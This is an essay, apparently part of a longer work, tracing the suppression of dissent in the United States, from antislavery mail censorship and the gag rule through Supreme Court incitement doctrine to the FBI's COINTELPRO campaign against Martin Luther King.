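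Jenkins and Stewart argue that the gag rule helped the abolitionists. Most white northerners cared little about enslaved people, but they cared about their own right to petition, and the rule suggested that slavery could survive only by restricting that right. The American Anti-Slavery Society grew from more than 400 local chapters in 1835 to 1,350 in 1838 and over 2,000 in 1840, when it claimed 200,000 members. However, it was already growing fast before the rule, and religious revivals had prepared much of its audience. The votes in Congress are better evidence of a backlash. About 20 representatives withdrew their support when the rule became stricter in 1840, and the House repealed it when northern Democrats, who had backed it to hold their party together, abandoned it.

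### Mobs, state laws and Helper's book

Northerners also used violence against abolitionists. Elijah Lovejoy, a minister and newspaper editor, left St. Louis in 1836 after criticising a mob that had burned a black man alive. He moved across the river to Alton, in the free state of Illinois, where mobs destroyed three of his printing presses. On 7 November 1837 he and armed supporters were guarding a fourth press in a warehouse when another mob attacked the building and shot him dead. Juries acquitted both the attackers and the defenders. John Quincy Adams compared the effect on the country to an earthquake. People who had ignored the abolitionists began to see them as defenders of a free press.

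In the South, the law usually supported the mob. An 1836 Virginia law required postmasters to report antislavery publications to a justice of the peace, who would have them burned. The law also made it a crime for members of abolition societies to enter the state and advocate abolition. Suppression continued for decades. *Ablaze* (2022), an essay in the journal *Southern Spaces*, describes how a mob raided the post office in Pendleton, South Carolina, in 1849 and burned antislavery mail on the village green. The authorities arrested a young man, John Barrett, for distributing such material.

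The censorship of Hinton Rowan Helper's *The Impending Crisis of the South* (1857) shows how far censorship had moved from its original purpose. Helper, a white North Carolinian, used census figures to argue that slavery kept non-slaveholding whites poor. He wanted them to vote slavery out and to remove black people from the country. Although he remarked that most slaves would gladly cut their masters' throats, he was writing for white voters.

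In December 1859 North Carolina arrested Daniel Worth, an elderly Wesleyan minister, for distributing the book. Juries convicted him under an 1830 law that legislators had passed in alarm over Walker's *Appeal*, and judges sentenced him to a year in prison. The state's supreme court upheld the conviction in 1860, holding that giving the book to a white man was enough to violate the law. Worth had already fled north while on bail.

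### John Brown's raid

The security argument was strongest in 1859. On the night of 16 October John Brown, a white abolitionist, led a small armed band into Harpers Ferry, Virginia, and seized the federal armoury. He had brought pikes to arm the slaves he expected to join him. His men killed five people, the first of them a free black railway worker, before marines captured him about 36 hours later. Virginia hanged him on 2 December. Six prominent northern abolitionists had secretly given him money, though not all knew his exact plan.

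For nearly 30 years slaveholders had warned that antislavery talk would lead to an armed attack, and John Brown's raid on Harpers Ferry was such an attack. Stephen Douglas, a leading northern Democrat, called it the natural result of the Republican Party's teachings. In January 1860 he proposed a federal law against conspiracies in one state to "invade, assail, or molest" the people, property or institutions of another. The law could have been used against anyone plotting another raid. But slavery was one of those institutions, so a prosecutor might also have argued that organising against it molested it. A Senate committee investigated the raid, found no wider conspiracy and recommended no new law.

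In 1859 southern postmasters were checking newspapers for dangerous opinions, but the authorities could have stopped Brown without censoring anyone. He had led the murder of five proslavery settlers in Kansas in 1856, and there was a reward for his capture. In August 1859 the secretary of war, who was responsible for the armoury, received an anonymous letter that named Brown and described his plan to attack it. He ignored the letter, partly because the writer had mistakenly placed the armoury in Maryland.

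### Why suppression worked in the South and failed in the North

Southern officials, juries and mobs mostly agreed on suppressing antislavery views. A postmaster who withheld an antislavery newspaper at most broke federal law, and a local jury was unlikely to convict him. Dissenters could keep quiet or leave. In 1827 the abolitionist editor Benjamin Lundy counted 106 antislavery societies in the slave states. Most were moderate, and some were already declining as Quakers moved west, but within ten years almost none remained.

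People could enforce the rules against antislavery material by watching their neighbours, so suppression did not depend on sophisticated surveillance. Georgia and Virginia had no large investigative police. White southerners who were not allowed to discuss slavery had little chance to learn how many others had doubts about it.

The North was hostile too. A Boston mob dragged Garrison through the streets in October 1835, and abolition would have lost a vote in almost any northern town. But suppression there depended on northern authorities, who would not cooperate. Alabama asked New York's governor to hand over the publisher it had indicted, and he refused because the man had never been in Alabama. Southern legislatures asked northern states to ban abolitionist publications, and none did. Printing was also cheap, and a mob that destroyed a press in one town could not stop printers in other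 towns.

Juries sometimes protected dissenters even where slavery was legal. In August 1835 officials in Washington arrested Reuben Crandall, a doctor, for having a trunk of abolitionist papers. A jury acquitted him of seditious libel the following April, but he had already spent eight months in jail, where he seems to have caught the tuberculosis that killed him less than two years later.

### Would better policing have prolonged slavery?

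More efficient interception of southern mail would have changed little, because postmasters were already stopping most of it. The abolitionists recovered by organising in the North, where the authorities lacked the legal power to stop them. Calhoun's bill would have provided some of that power and failed by only six votes, but it covered only mail bound for states that banned abolitionist material. Suppressing the movement would have required a law against sending abolitionist newspapers and petitions anywhere. A government with that law and a modern ability to read mail could have identified the society's donors and subscribers within weeks.

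Better identity checks would also have hindered the antislavery movement. In 1838 Frederick Douglass, who became the most influential black abolitionist in the country, escaped from slavery in Maryland by train. He carried a sailor's papers that described a man who looked quite different from him, but the conductor barely glanced at them. If the papers had included a photograph, Douglass would probably have been sent back.

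Harsher enforcement might instead have produced a larger backlash. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required northern officials to help return escaped slaves, and it turned many people who had ignored slavery against it. In 1854 federal troops marched the captured Anthony Burns through Boston past crowds of about 50,000. But people could act on their anger because newspapers reported it and they could vote for antislavery candidates. A government that controlled the press and elections could have survived much more resentment.

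Dissent was also only one cause of abolition. The Republicans who won the election of 1860 promised to keep slavery out of new territories but said they would leave it alone where it already existed. Slavery ended when it did because southern states seceded and lost a war that killed roughly 700,000 people. Economic historians have generally found that slavery was still profitable in 1860, so there is little reason to think it would soon have collapsed without a war.

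Enslaved people helped to make the Civil War a war against slavery. W. E. B. Du Bois argued in *Black Reconstruction* (1935) that they waged a "general strike" by leaving the plantations. Around half a million reached Union lines, and about 180,000 black men served in the Union army. Other historians, such as James McPherson, give more weight to Lincoln and the army, because an escape meant lasting freedom only if Union troops held the territory. Stricter censorship of the mail could not have prevented escapes on that scale.

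Abolitionist agitation still helped to cause the Civil War. When South Carolina explained its secession in December 1860, its complaints included that northern states had allowed abolition societies to incite its slaves with "emissaries, books and pictures". If the authorities had silenced those societies in the 1830s, the South might have felt safe enough to stay in the Union. That might have at least delayed the war, but slavery might have lasted for decades longer. Officials who counted only the deaths they were trying to prevent would have considered the policy a success, even though nearly 4 million people were enslaved by 1860.

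## How American courts limited dangerous advocacy, from Schenck to Brandenburg

The senators who debated Calhoun's mail bill in 1836 had to interpret the First Amendment themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court made no major ruling on its protection of speech until 1919, after Congress had made it a crime to obstruct wartime recruiting. Over the next 50 years, the justices moved from allowing punishment for words that might do harm to requiring proof that they were likely to cause a crime almost immediately. In 1951, the justices adopted a rule that weighed the size of a feared disaster against its probability, much as many people now reason about catastrophe.

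### Schenck, Debs and "clear and present danger"

Congress passed the Espionage Act in June 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War. It covered spying, but prosecutors used it mostly against critics of the war.

Charles Schenck was general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia. In August 1917 the party decided to print 15,000 leaflets for men whom draft boards had approved for service, and it gave Schenck $125 for postage, according to the court's opinion as reprinted by FindLaw. The leaflet compared a conscript to a convict and said the draft violated the constitutional ban on slavery, but the only step it clearly proposed was a petition for repeal. Schenck received six months in prison.

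Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the conviction for a unanimous court in *Schenck v. United States* in March 1919. He admitted that the leaflet would have been lawful in ordinary times. He wrote that the question was whether words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress had a right to prevent, and he compared Schenck to a man falsely shouting fire in a theatre. The comparison is poor because a theatre crowd has no time to find out whether there is a fire, whereas a drafted man could read the leaflet, think about it and ask others about it.

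A week later the court upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had won almost 1 million votes for president in 1912. In June 1918 he had spoken to about 1,200 people in Canton, Ohio, after visiting three socialists jailed for helping someone avoid draft registration. He took care not to advocate anything illegal, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Debs v. United States (1919)*. He told the crowd that he had to be prudent, which Holmes (1919), in *Debs v. United States*, took as a hint that Debs meant more than he said. Holmes asked whether the "natural and intended effect" of the speech would be to obstruct recruiting, but not how near or how great the danger was, so his new test did not protect Debs.

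Debs entered prison on 13 April 1919, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *When Freedom of Speech Hit an All-Time Low* (2018). The fighting in World War I had ended five months earlier, so he could no longer obstruct recruiting for the war. He ran for president from prison in 1920, again won almost 1 million votes, and was released in December 1921 after President Warren Harding commuted his sentence.

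### Holmes changes his position

Holmes privately regretted that the government had brought the Debs case, though he never said that he had decided it wrongly. Over the following months he discussed free speech with Judge Learned Hand and the political scientist Harold Laski, while the law professor Ernst Freund attacked the ruling in *The New Republic*. In November 1919 Holmes dissented when the court upheld another set of convictions.

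In August 1918, during the First World War, Jacob Abrams and four other Russian immigrants printed 5,000 leaflets in English and Yiddish and threw some of them from a window in New York to protest President Woodrow Wilson's decision to send troops to Russia after its revolution. The leaflets called for a general strike and told munitions workers that their bullets would kill Russians as well as Germans. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that such a strike would also cripple the war against Germany. Three of the defendants were sentenced to 20 years in prison. In *Abrams v. United States Dissent*, Holmes (1919) thought the defendants had as much right to publish the leaflets as the government had to publish the Constitution.

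Holmes argued that Congress could punish opinions only when they threatened immediate harm or the speaker intended it. In *Abrams v. United States*, as reprinted by Teaching American History, he wrote that nobody could suppose that a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" presented such a danger. He also argued that persecution is logical for people who have no doubts, but that people who realise that "time has upset many fighting faiths" may come to prefer "free trade in ideas". He would have tolerated even opinions "fraught with death" unless an immediate check was needed to save the country.

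In his Abrams dissent, Holmes went further than he needed to when he called an idea's success in open competition the best test of truth. Slavery had wide support for centuries and was still wrong. But the case for letting Abrams publish requires only that open debate be better than officials at picking out true opinions, and Holmes makes that case well.

The dissent did not help the defendants. The government released Abrams and three others in 1921 on condition that they leave for Soviet Russia. One of them, Mollie Steimer, was still an anarchist, and the Soviet government expelled her two years later.

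### Must a government wait for the fire?

In 1919 Benjamin Gitlow arranged the printing of 16,000 copies of a socialist newspaper containing the *Left Wing Manifesto*, which called for mass strikes to destroy the parliamentary state. In 1902, after an anarchist assassinated President William McKinley, New York had made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of government. The state convicted Gitlow under that law. The manifesto said that this was "not the moment of revolution" and that the struggle might last for decades. Prosecutors offered no evidence that it had affected anyone.

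In *Gitlow v. People of New York* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Gitlow's conviction. Justice Edward Sanford wrote that once legislators had decided a class of speech was dangerous, courts need not ask whether a particular pamphlet was dangerous. He compared revolutionary speech to a spark that may smoulder and then burst into a great fire, and said the state may put it out early. He also quoted an Illinois judgment saying that if a state had to wait until the danger was certain, its right to protect itself would begin only when no courts were left to enforce the law.

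Holmes replied in dissent that "every idea is an incitement", because anyone who believes an idea may act on it. He saw no chance that Gitlow's "redundant discourse" would start an immediate uprising. He added that if most people eventually came to accept dictatorship by the working class, free speech meant letting them have their way. This is hard to accept, since such a dictatorship could abolish free speech for everyone who came later. Popper's answer was to allow the argument but use force against people who refused to argue.

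In 1927, Justice Louis Brandeis considered the case of Anita Whitney, whom California had convicted for helping to organise the state's Communist Labor Party, although she had argued at its founding convention for winning power through elections. Brandeis wrote that no danger from speech is clear and present if there is still "opportunity for full discussion" before the harm occurs (quoted in University of Baltimore, *Whitney v. California*), and that the remedy in that case is more speech. He also warned that fear alone cannot justify suppression, since "men feared witches and burnt women" (quoted by the National Constitution Center).

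Imminence matters in Brandeis's rule because, unless the harm is immediate, critics have time to answer the speaker and persuade the audience, and police have time to investigate anyone who starts preparing a crime. But Brandeis voted to uphold Whitney's conviction because she had not argued at trial that there was no imminent danger. California's governor pardoned her about a month after the ruling and, according to Milestone Documents' *Whitney v. California*, referred to Brandeis's opinion.

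### Dennis and the gravity of the evil

By 1948 the American authorities had more reason to fear Communists. The Soviet Union controlled eastern Europe, and its agents had recruited spies through the American Communist Party. That July, prosecutors charged the party's leaders under the Smith Act of 1940, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that advocated it. They accused the leaders of conspiring to organise a party that would teach the duty of revolution, not of espionage or planning an uprising.

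The trial lasted nine months and produced a record of 16,000 pages, much of it about the meaning of books by Marx, Lenin and Stalin. The defendants said they expected violence only because the ruling classes would never allow peaceful change. In October 1949 the jury convicted all 11. The judge sentenced ten of them to five years in prison and one to three years, and fined each $10,000.

Hand heard their appeal in 1950. As a trial judge in 1917, he had ruled that an antiwar magazine could use the mails unless it directly urged readers to break the law, but a higher court had reversed him. In this case he had to apply the "clear and present danger" test, and the government had presented no evidence of a present danger of revolution, according to the encyclopedia article *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*. The University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States* reports the view that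 he still privately preferred his 1917 approach but felt bound by the Supreme Court's precedents.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, Hand asked how long a government that has discovered a conspiracy must wait before acting. He answered that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger.

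Hand stated this test in words, though he had used algebra in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. If P is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and C is the damage done by restricting speech, the restriction is justified when P × G is greater than C. A remote danger can therefore justify censorship if it is grave enough, so the requirement that the danger be "present" now has little effect.

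In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's formula. He wrote that a government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He described the party as disciplined and ready to strike when its leaders judged the time right, and world conditions as "inflammable".

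Vinson used the formula loosely. He never estimated P, and he said that even a revolt doomed to fail would do enough damage to justify Congress in preventing it. If so, G should have been the damage from a failed revolt, which is much smaller than the loss of the whole system of government. He also held that the judge, not the jury, should decide whether the danger was sufficient, so the jury convicted the defendants without deciding whether they had put anybody at risk.

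### What the formula allows when the stakes are very large

Suppose banning a movement's literature and jailing its leaders does as much harm as 100 deaths. The table shows how likely a disaster would have to be for these measures to pass Hand's test.

| Feared harm | Deaths if it happens | Probability above which the ban passes |
|---|---|---|
| A riot | 20 | Never, since even a certain riot costs less than the ban |
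| A bomb in a crowded building | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |

The 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction are 80 times the assumed harm of the ban. Even if the ban removed only a tenth of that risk, it would prevent 800 expected deaths and easily pass the test. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a million from one in 100 million by listening to a speech, so an official can justify almost any restriction by mentioning extinction. The belief that heresy led to eternal damnation could justify almost any restriction too.

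Censorship might also cause catastrophes, and counting them could weaken this conclusion. A ban on alarming claims about pathogens could silence a technician who knows that a laboratory is leaking. If that added another one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the two risks would cancel out. Hand's formula can include such effects, but with stakes this large, the answer depends on differences in probability too small for anyone to measure.

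Another way is to refuse to weigh at all until the danger meets a minimum standard.

### Yates, Brandenburg and the three-part test

After *Dennis*, the government charged more than 100 lower-ranking Communists under the Smith Act. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), which concerned 14 party leaders in California, the Supreme Court ordered the acquittal of five and allowed new trials for the other nine. Justice John Marshall Harlan distinguished teaching people to believe that revolution is right from urging them to act on that belief. The urged action did not have to be imminent, but prosecutors had little evidence that met even this standard, and they dropped the remaining charges.

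In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan in Ohio, invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm. The film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to "suppress the white, Caucasian race", there might have to be some "revengeance", and he announced a march on Congress. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

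The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) reversed the conviction without dissent and overruled the Whitney decision. A state may now punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if three conditions hold:

- **Intent.** The speaker must direct the words towards producing lawless action. A historian who describes a successful riot does not meet this condition, even if a reader copies it.
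- **Imminence.** The lawless action must be about to happen. In 1973 the court protected a protester who had shouted about taking the street "later", because he was at most urging a crime at some indefinite time.
- **Likelihood.** The words must be likely to produce the action. If a speaker urges a bored crowd to storm a police station and nobody is likely to move, the state cannot punish the speech as incitement.

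Someone who tells an angry mob outside the house of Mill's corn dealer to burn it down probably meets all three conditions, while someone who prints the same thing in a newspaper probably fails the last two.

Unlike Hand's formula, Brandenburg's three conditions do not include the gravity of the harm, and a strong showing on one condition cannot make up for failing another. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction fails the likelihood condition, however many people would die. A speech that will probably lead to violence in ten years fails the imminence condition.

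The justices never formally overruled Dennis, and they wrote as if it had followed this principle. Justice William O. Douglas, who had dissented in 1951, wrote more candidly that Dennis had distorted the earlier test "beyond recognition" and that the threats in the cases he had reviewed were "often loud but always puny".

### Does imminence come too late?

Brandenburg's rule rests on the assumption that the damage will be limited if the authorities wait too long. A riot may destroy a street before the police arrive, but the city will survive. An engineered pathogen, however, might spread around the world before anybody knew who had released it. A government that waited until the release was imminent might have hours to act or no time at all, which makes Sanford's argument about the spark much stronger.

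Brandenburg limits punishment for advocacy but not for preparation, so police do not have to wait until a pathogen is about to escape. American law bans developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and people who agree to make one are guilty of conspiracy even if they plan to release it years later. A speech in favour of human extinction can also give police a reason to look for such preparations, although watching people because of their opinions can suppress dissent.

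Technical instructions are harder to judge under an incitement test, because they can make a catastrophe possible without urging anyone to cause it. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals. The judges treated the book as assistance to a crime, which Brandenburg did not protect. A government could treat a recipe for a pathogen the same way, though it would have more trouble with a biologist who published one in good faith. A 1979 dispute over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb raised a similar problem.

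Brandenburg protects a movement that openly persuades people, over many years, that mass murder is right, until its arguments are likely to cause imminent violence. That protection may prove to be a mistake if even one convert later acts in secret. But punishing the movement earlier would require officials to predict which doctrines lead to catastrophe, and the officials who made such predictions about Schenck, Debs and Abrams were wrong.

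### Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

The Supreme Court approved an important exception in 2010. Federal law bans "material support", including training and expert advice, to groups the secretary of state lists as foreign terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group fighting the Turkish state, to pursue its aims peacefully by using international law and petitioning the United Nations.

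In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against a group that wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to resolve disputes peacefully. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such help could free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. He did not apply Brandenburg because he treated the law against aiding foreign terrorist groups as a ban on support, not on advocacy. An American could still praise the party independently, but could be imprisoned for advising it in coordination with its members.

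Justice Stephen Breyer objected that the government had not shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them commit violence. He added that the argument about legitimacy has no natural stopping point, since independent praise may also make a group look legitimate. Like Hand, the majority accepted the government's judgement about a grave danger without asking whether this particular speech was likely to cause it. The exception is narrow as long as the list of banned groups is accurate.

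### Protection during the danger and after it

Schenck, Debs, Abrams, Gitlow, Whitney and the 11 Communist leaders all lost in the Supreme Court. Most of those who got out early were freed by a president or governor after the public's fear had faded. By the time the court changed course in Yates, the American Communist Party had already lost most of its members, partly because of the prosecutions and partly because Soviet leaders had admitted to some of Stalin's crimes and crushed an uprising in Hungary.

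One exception is Angelo Herndon, a young black Communist who organised black and white unemployed workers in Atlanta. In 1933 a Georgia jury convicted him of attempting to incite insurrection, under a law adapted from the state's older laws against slave revolts. He was sentenced to 18 to 20 years on a chain gang. The Supreme Court freed him in 1937 by five votes to four, for lack of evidence that he had incited anyone. He was a real threat to segregation, and the Court helped him when that could still make a difference, decades before segregation ended.

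Herndon's trial lawyer, Benjamin Davis, was one of the 11 men convicted in 1949. Davis had fought segregation on New York's city council, and he defended Stalin. Like Rousseau in Mill's example, he was badly wrong about some things and right about others that most Americans had not yet accepted. Imprisoning him for his views on revolution also removed an opponent of segregation.

The Brandenburg rule, which had freed a Klansman, later protected the civil rights movement from a ruinous judgment. In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. One of its leaders, Charles Evers, warned that people who broke the boycott would have their necks broken. Mississippi's courts held the boycott's supporters liable for more than $1 million. The Supreme Court did not overturn the award until 1982, 16 years after the boycott began. It did so partly because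 the violence the merchants cited had happened weeks or months after Evers's speeches.

Judges can still find that a speech meets Brandenburg's conditions. In December 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court held that Donald Trump's speech to an armed crowd before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 was unprotected incitement. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 without ruling on whether the speech was protected.

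Governments can also avoid the test by using powers other than criminal law. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to deport foreign students and academics who had spoken in support of Palestinians, relying partly on a law that lets the secretary of state act on foreign-policy grounds without proving incitement. In September, Judge William Young in Boston ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment and that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. By then Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University, had spent more than three months in detention.

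## The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI secretly punished dissenters without having to prove in court that they had broken the law. Its best-known target was Martin Luther King Jr., the Baptist minister who led a nonviolent campaign against racial segregation. FBI officials treated King as a threat to national security and tried to ruin him, though hardly anyone now disputes that he was right about segregation.

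Most of the evidence comes from the Bureau's own memoranda. A Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho obtained them in 1975 and questioned many of the officials involved. The Church Committee concluded in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) that the campaign against King "violated the law and fundamental human decency".

### What COINTELPRO was

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's name for covert actions meant to disrupt political groups inside the United States. According to the Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976), the Bureau approved 2,370 of these actions under five programmes.

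| Programme | Dates | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1956–71 | Party members, and later people thought to be under the party's influence |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | A small Trotskyist party and its allies in antiwar protests |
| "White Hate" | 1964–71 | 17 Ku Klux Klan organisations and nine others, such as the American Nazi Party |
| "Black Nationalist" | 1967–71 | Groups ranging from the Black Panthers to King's own organisation |
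| "New Left" | 1968–71 | Antiwar students, underground newspapers and the whole of Antioch College |

The Communist Party programme accounted for more than half of the actions. Some were trivial, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators, but others were cruel or dangerous. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, asked employers to fire people, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers.

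The Bureau had used these methods against foreign spies. Its officials told the committee that they began using them against Americans because the Supreme Court had made it impossible to prosecute Communists. The dates don't quite fit, since the first programme began in August 1956, ten months before the *Yates* ruling. But the earlier trials had exposed more than 100 of the Bureau's informants, and officials wanted another way to weaken the party.

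### Stanley Levison and the Communist Party

The FBI opened a file on King in 1959 but took little interest in him until early 1962, when it learned how much he relied on Stanley Levison. Levison was a white New York lawyer and businessman who raised money and drafted speeches for King and his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC).

The Bureau had good reason to be curious about Levison. Two of its informants, the brothers Jack and Morris Childs, worked close to the Communist Party's leaders and had reported that Levison helped manage the party's secret finances in the early 1950s. The party had helped Soviet spies in the 1940s and still took money from Moscow. But Levison seems to have drifted away from the party around the time he met King in 1956, and historians have found no evidence that he advised King on its behalf.

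In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy urged King to break with Levison and with Jack O'Dell, an SCLC employee who had also been a Communist. Kennedy had just sent Congress a civil rights bill, and some of its opponents were calling the movement a Communist plot. King asked for proof, but the FBI would not risk exposing its informants. King let O'Dell go and stopped dealing with Levison directly, but kept consulting him through another lawyer. He was probably being loyal to a friend, but officials who already suspected Levison thought the secrecy confirmed their suspicions.

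### How Hoover overturned his own experts' finding

The FBI's investigators repeatedly found that Communists had little influence on King, according to the House committee that later investigated his murder (National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination*). In April 1962, the Atlanta field office reported no significant Communist influence on him. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director since 1924, nevertheless had King's name added to a list of people who might aid subversion in a national emergency. The FBI began a full investigation that autumn.

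In August 1963, shortly before the March on Washington, the Domestic Intelligence Division sent Hoover a study concluding that the Communist Party had put enormous effort into influencing black Americans but had largely failed. Hoover wrote back that the same division had once assured him that Fidel Castro was not a Communist, and that "time alone proved you wrong".

King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech at the march on 28 August. Within two days William Sullivan, the head of the division, wrote that the director was correct. He cited the speech's power over large crowds, but no new evidence about Communists, and said the Bureau must mark King as "the most dangerous Negro of the future in this Nation". Sullivan later testified that he and his staff had feared for their jobs. By then he had fallen out with Hoover and had a motive to blame him, but other agents from the division told the House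 committee under oath that the original finding had been their honest professional judgement.

Hoover's comparison with Castro also made it almost impossible to clear King, because if experts had once missed a hidden Communist, their failure to find one now proved nothing. Headquarters reasoned similarly about one of King's advisers. When a field office concluded that the man did not sympathise with the party, headquarters conceded that there might be no evidence he was a Communist, but replied that "neither is there any substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist" and ordered the investigation to continue. The Church Committee called this a theory of "guilty until proven innocent".

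An investigator can reasonably keep looking after finding nothing, because spies hide, but his suspicion should weaken the longer he finds nothing. Suppose an official starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the Communist Party controls King, and thinks each month of wiretapping would have a 30 per cent chance of revealing that control if it existed. After six months without evidence, he should put the chance of control at about 3 per cent. Hoover's reasoning would have left it at 20 per cent however long agents listened.

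### Wiretaps, hotel bugs and an anonymous letter

In October 1963, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, approved wiretaps on King's home and the SCLC's offices. He had decided against wiretapping King in July, but he worried that King was still in touch with Levison and that a scandal could defeat the civil rights bill.

On 23 December, FBI officials met for nine hours to discuss ways of "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader". They still wanted proof of his dependence on Communists, but they also told agents to collect information about his private life that could discredit him. About two weeks later, agents hid a microphone in his bedroom at the Willard Hotel in Washington. They installed at least 14 more in his hotel rooms over the next two years. Wiretaps needed the attorney general's approval, but until 1965 Hoover could authorise microphones himself.

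The microphones recorded evidence of extramarital affairs, which were unrelated to the Soviet Union. This was mission creep, the use of a power against targets other than those that originally justified it. The Bureau had learned to disrupt hostile agents by finding their weaknesses, and it was now using the same method against a minister whose political work was lawful.

Hoover also resented King personally. King had criticised the FBI in 1962 for failing to pursue civil rights violations in the South. On 18 November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was "the most notorious liar in the country". A few days later the Bureau anonymously posted King a tape of its recordings and a letter threatening to expose him. The letter gave him 34 days to act and said, "There is but one way out for you." King's wife opened the package in January 1965, after the deadline had passed. His associates said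 he took the letter as an attempt to drive him to suicide.

Sullivan testified that Hoover had authorised the package and that its purpose was to blackmail King into silence. He did not remember the letter and suggested that colleagues had planted the draft found in his files. The House committee could not establish who was personally responsible.

The campaign continued after its original justification had weakened. In August 1967 the Bureau named the SCLC as a target of its programme against black nationalist "hate" groups, although the SCLC preached nonviolence and racial integration. George Moore ran the section in charge, which had inherited the target. When the Church Committee asked him why the SCLC was included, he mentioned the old Communist inquiry and said, "I cannot explain it satisfactorily."

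In March 1968, FBI headquarters ordered agents to prevent the rise of a black "messiah" and named King as someone who could become one if he abandoned nonviolence. An assassin killed him in Memphis a month later. The House committee found no evidence that FBI staff had deliberately helped bring about the murder. In 1969, Bureau officials were still trying to stop Congress from making King's birthday a national holiday.

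### The Klan, the riots and the Bureau's defence

FBI officials had to deal with some real dangers. In June 1964, Klansmen in Mississippi murdered three civil rights workers with the help of a deputy sheriff. Agents complained that local police often would not act against the Klan. In the summer of 1967, about 70 people died in riots in Newark and Detroit. Clarence Kelley, who became director in 1973, said that for the FBI to have done less "would have been an abdication of its responsibilities to the American people".

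The programme against the Klan is the best evidence for his view. Agents mostly kept to the organisations on their original list and did not move on to lawful conservative groups. They also used fewer dangerous methods than they later used against black groups. The Bureau attributed this precision to its excellent informants inside the Klan, and Moore called the programme one of the most effective he had seen. His opinion isn't independent evidence, and prosecutions were also weakening the Klan at the time. Still, the programme counts against the claim that secret powers used against violent people always spread to peaceful ones.

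The apparent successes encouraged officials to use the same methods elsewhere. The Church Committee found that each new programme had less clearly defined targets than the last. Agents argued that smaller groups would be less violent, so they tried to discourage people from joining groups that merely had the "potential" for violence. About 39 per cent of the actions against the New Left aimed to stop people from speaking, teaching, writing or publishing.

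Some FBI actions also made violence more likely. In 1970 the Los Angeles office planned to tell a rival black organisation called US where and when the Black Panthers would be meeting, although US members had already killed four Panthers. The San Diego office had earlier claimed credit for "a substantial amount of the unrest" in one neighbourhood. Moore testified that, as far as he knew, nobody whom agents had falsely labelled as an informer had died as a result. When asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

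The two congressional committees explained the abuses differently. The House committee concluded that the campaign against King lasted so long and was so intense "only because of Hoover's deep personal dislike". If so, a fairer director might have prevented it. Frank Church wrote in his preface to the Church Committee's report that no single administration, party or man had produced the problems. Hoover's hatred probably explains the intensity of the campaign against King, but not why every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Richard Nixon accepted political intelligence from government agencies. Nor does it explain why the FBI investigated the NAACP, a moderate civil rights group, for more than 25 years, even though the FBI reported in the first year that the group tended to steer clear of Communists.

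### Why the campaign did not stop civil rights laws

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, while the FBI was tapping King's telephones. Many of the Bureau's attempts to embarrass King failed. Agents asked a cardinal to stop Pope Paul VI from meeting King, but the pope received him in September 1964. Springfield College gave King an honorary degree although agents had tried to talk it out of it.

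The Bureau could not easily use its most damaging material, because releasing the tapes openly would have required it to explain why it was bugging a minister's bedroom. In his record of the December 1963 meeting, Sullivan stressed that the investigation must produce results "without embarrassment to the Bureau". Several journalists said the FBI had offered them recordings or transcripts, or that they knew such material was available. Former officials denied it, and no major newspaper published any of the material.

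Johnson received FBI reports about King and kept working with him when it suited them both. Churches, unions and several other black organisations also supported the civil rights bills. Television pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers in Birmingham and Selma moved many white voters, and this evidence of police violence did not depend on King's private conduct.

The campaign still did harm. King lost O'Dell and, for a time, direct contact with one of his closest advisers. People close to him described the strain of knowing that agents had recorded his private life. In 1967 he lost many allies by opposing the Vietnam War while the FBI was spreading hostile stories about him, so it is hard to say how much the Bureau added to his isolation. Less famous targets had fewer friends to protect them. An employee of the Urban League, another civil rights organisation, lost their job after agents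 approached a contact at a foundation that funded the League. In another case, the Bureau's St. Louis office listed a couple's separation as a "tangible result" of its anonymous letter.

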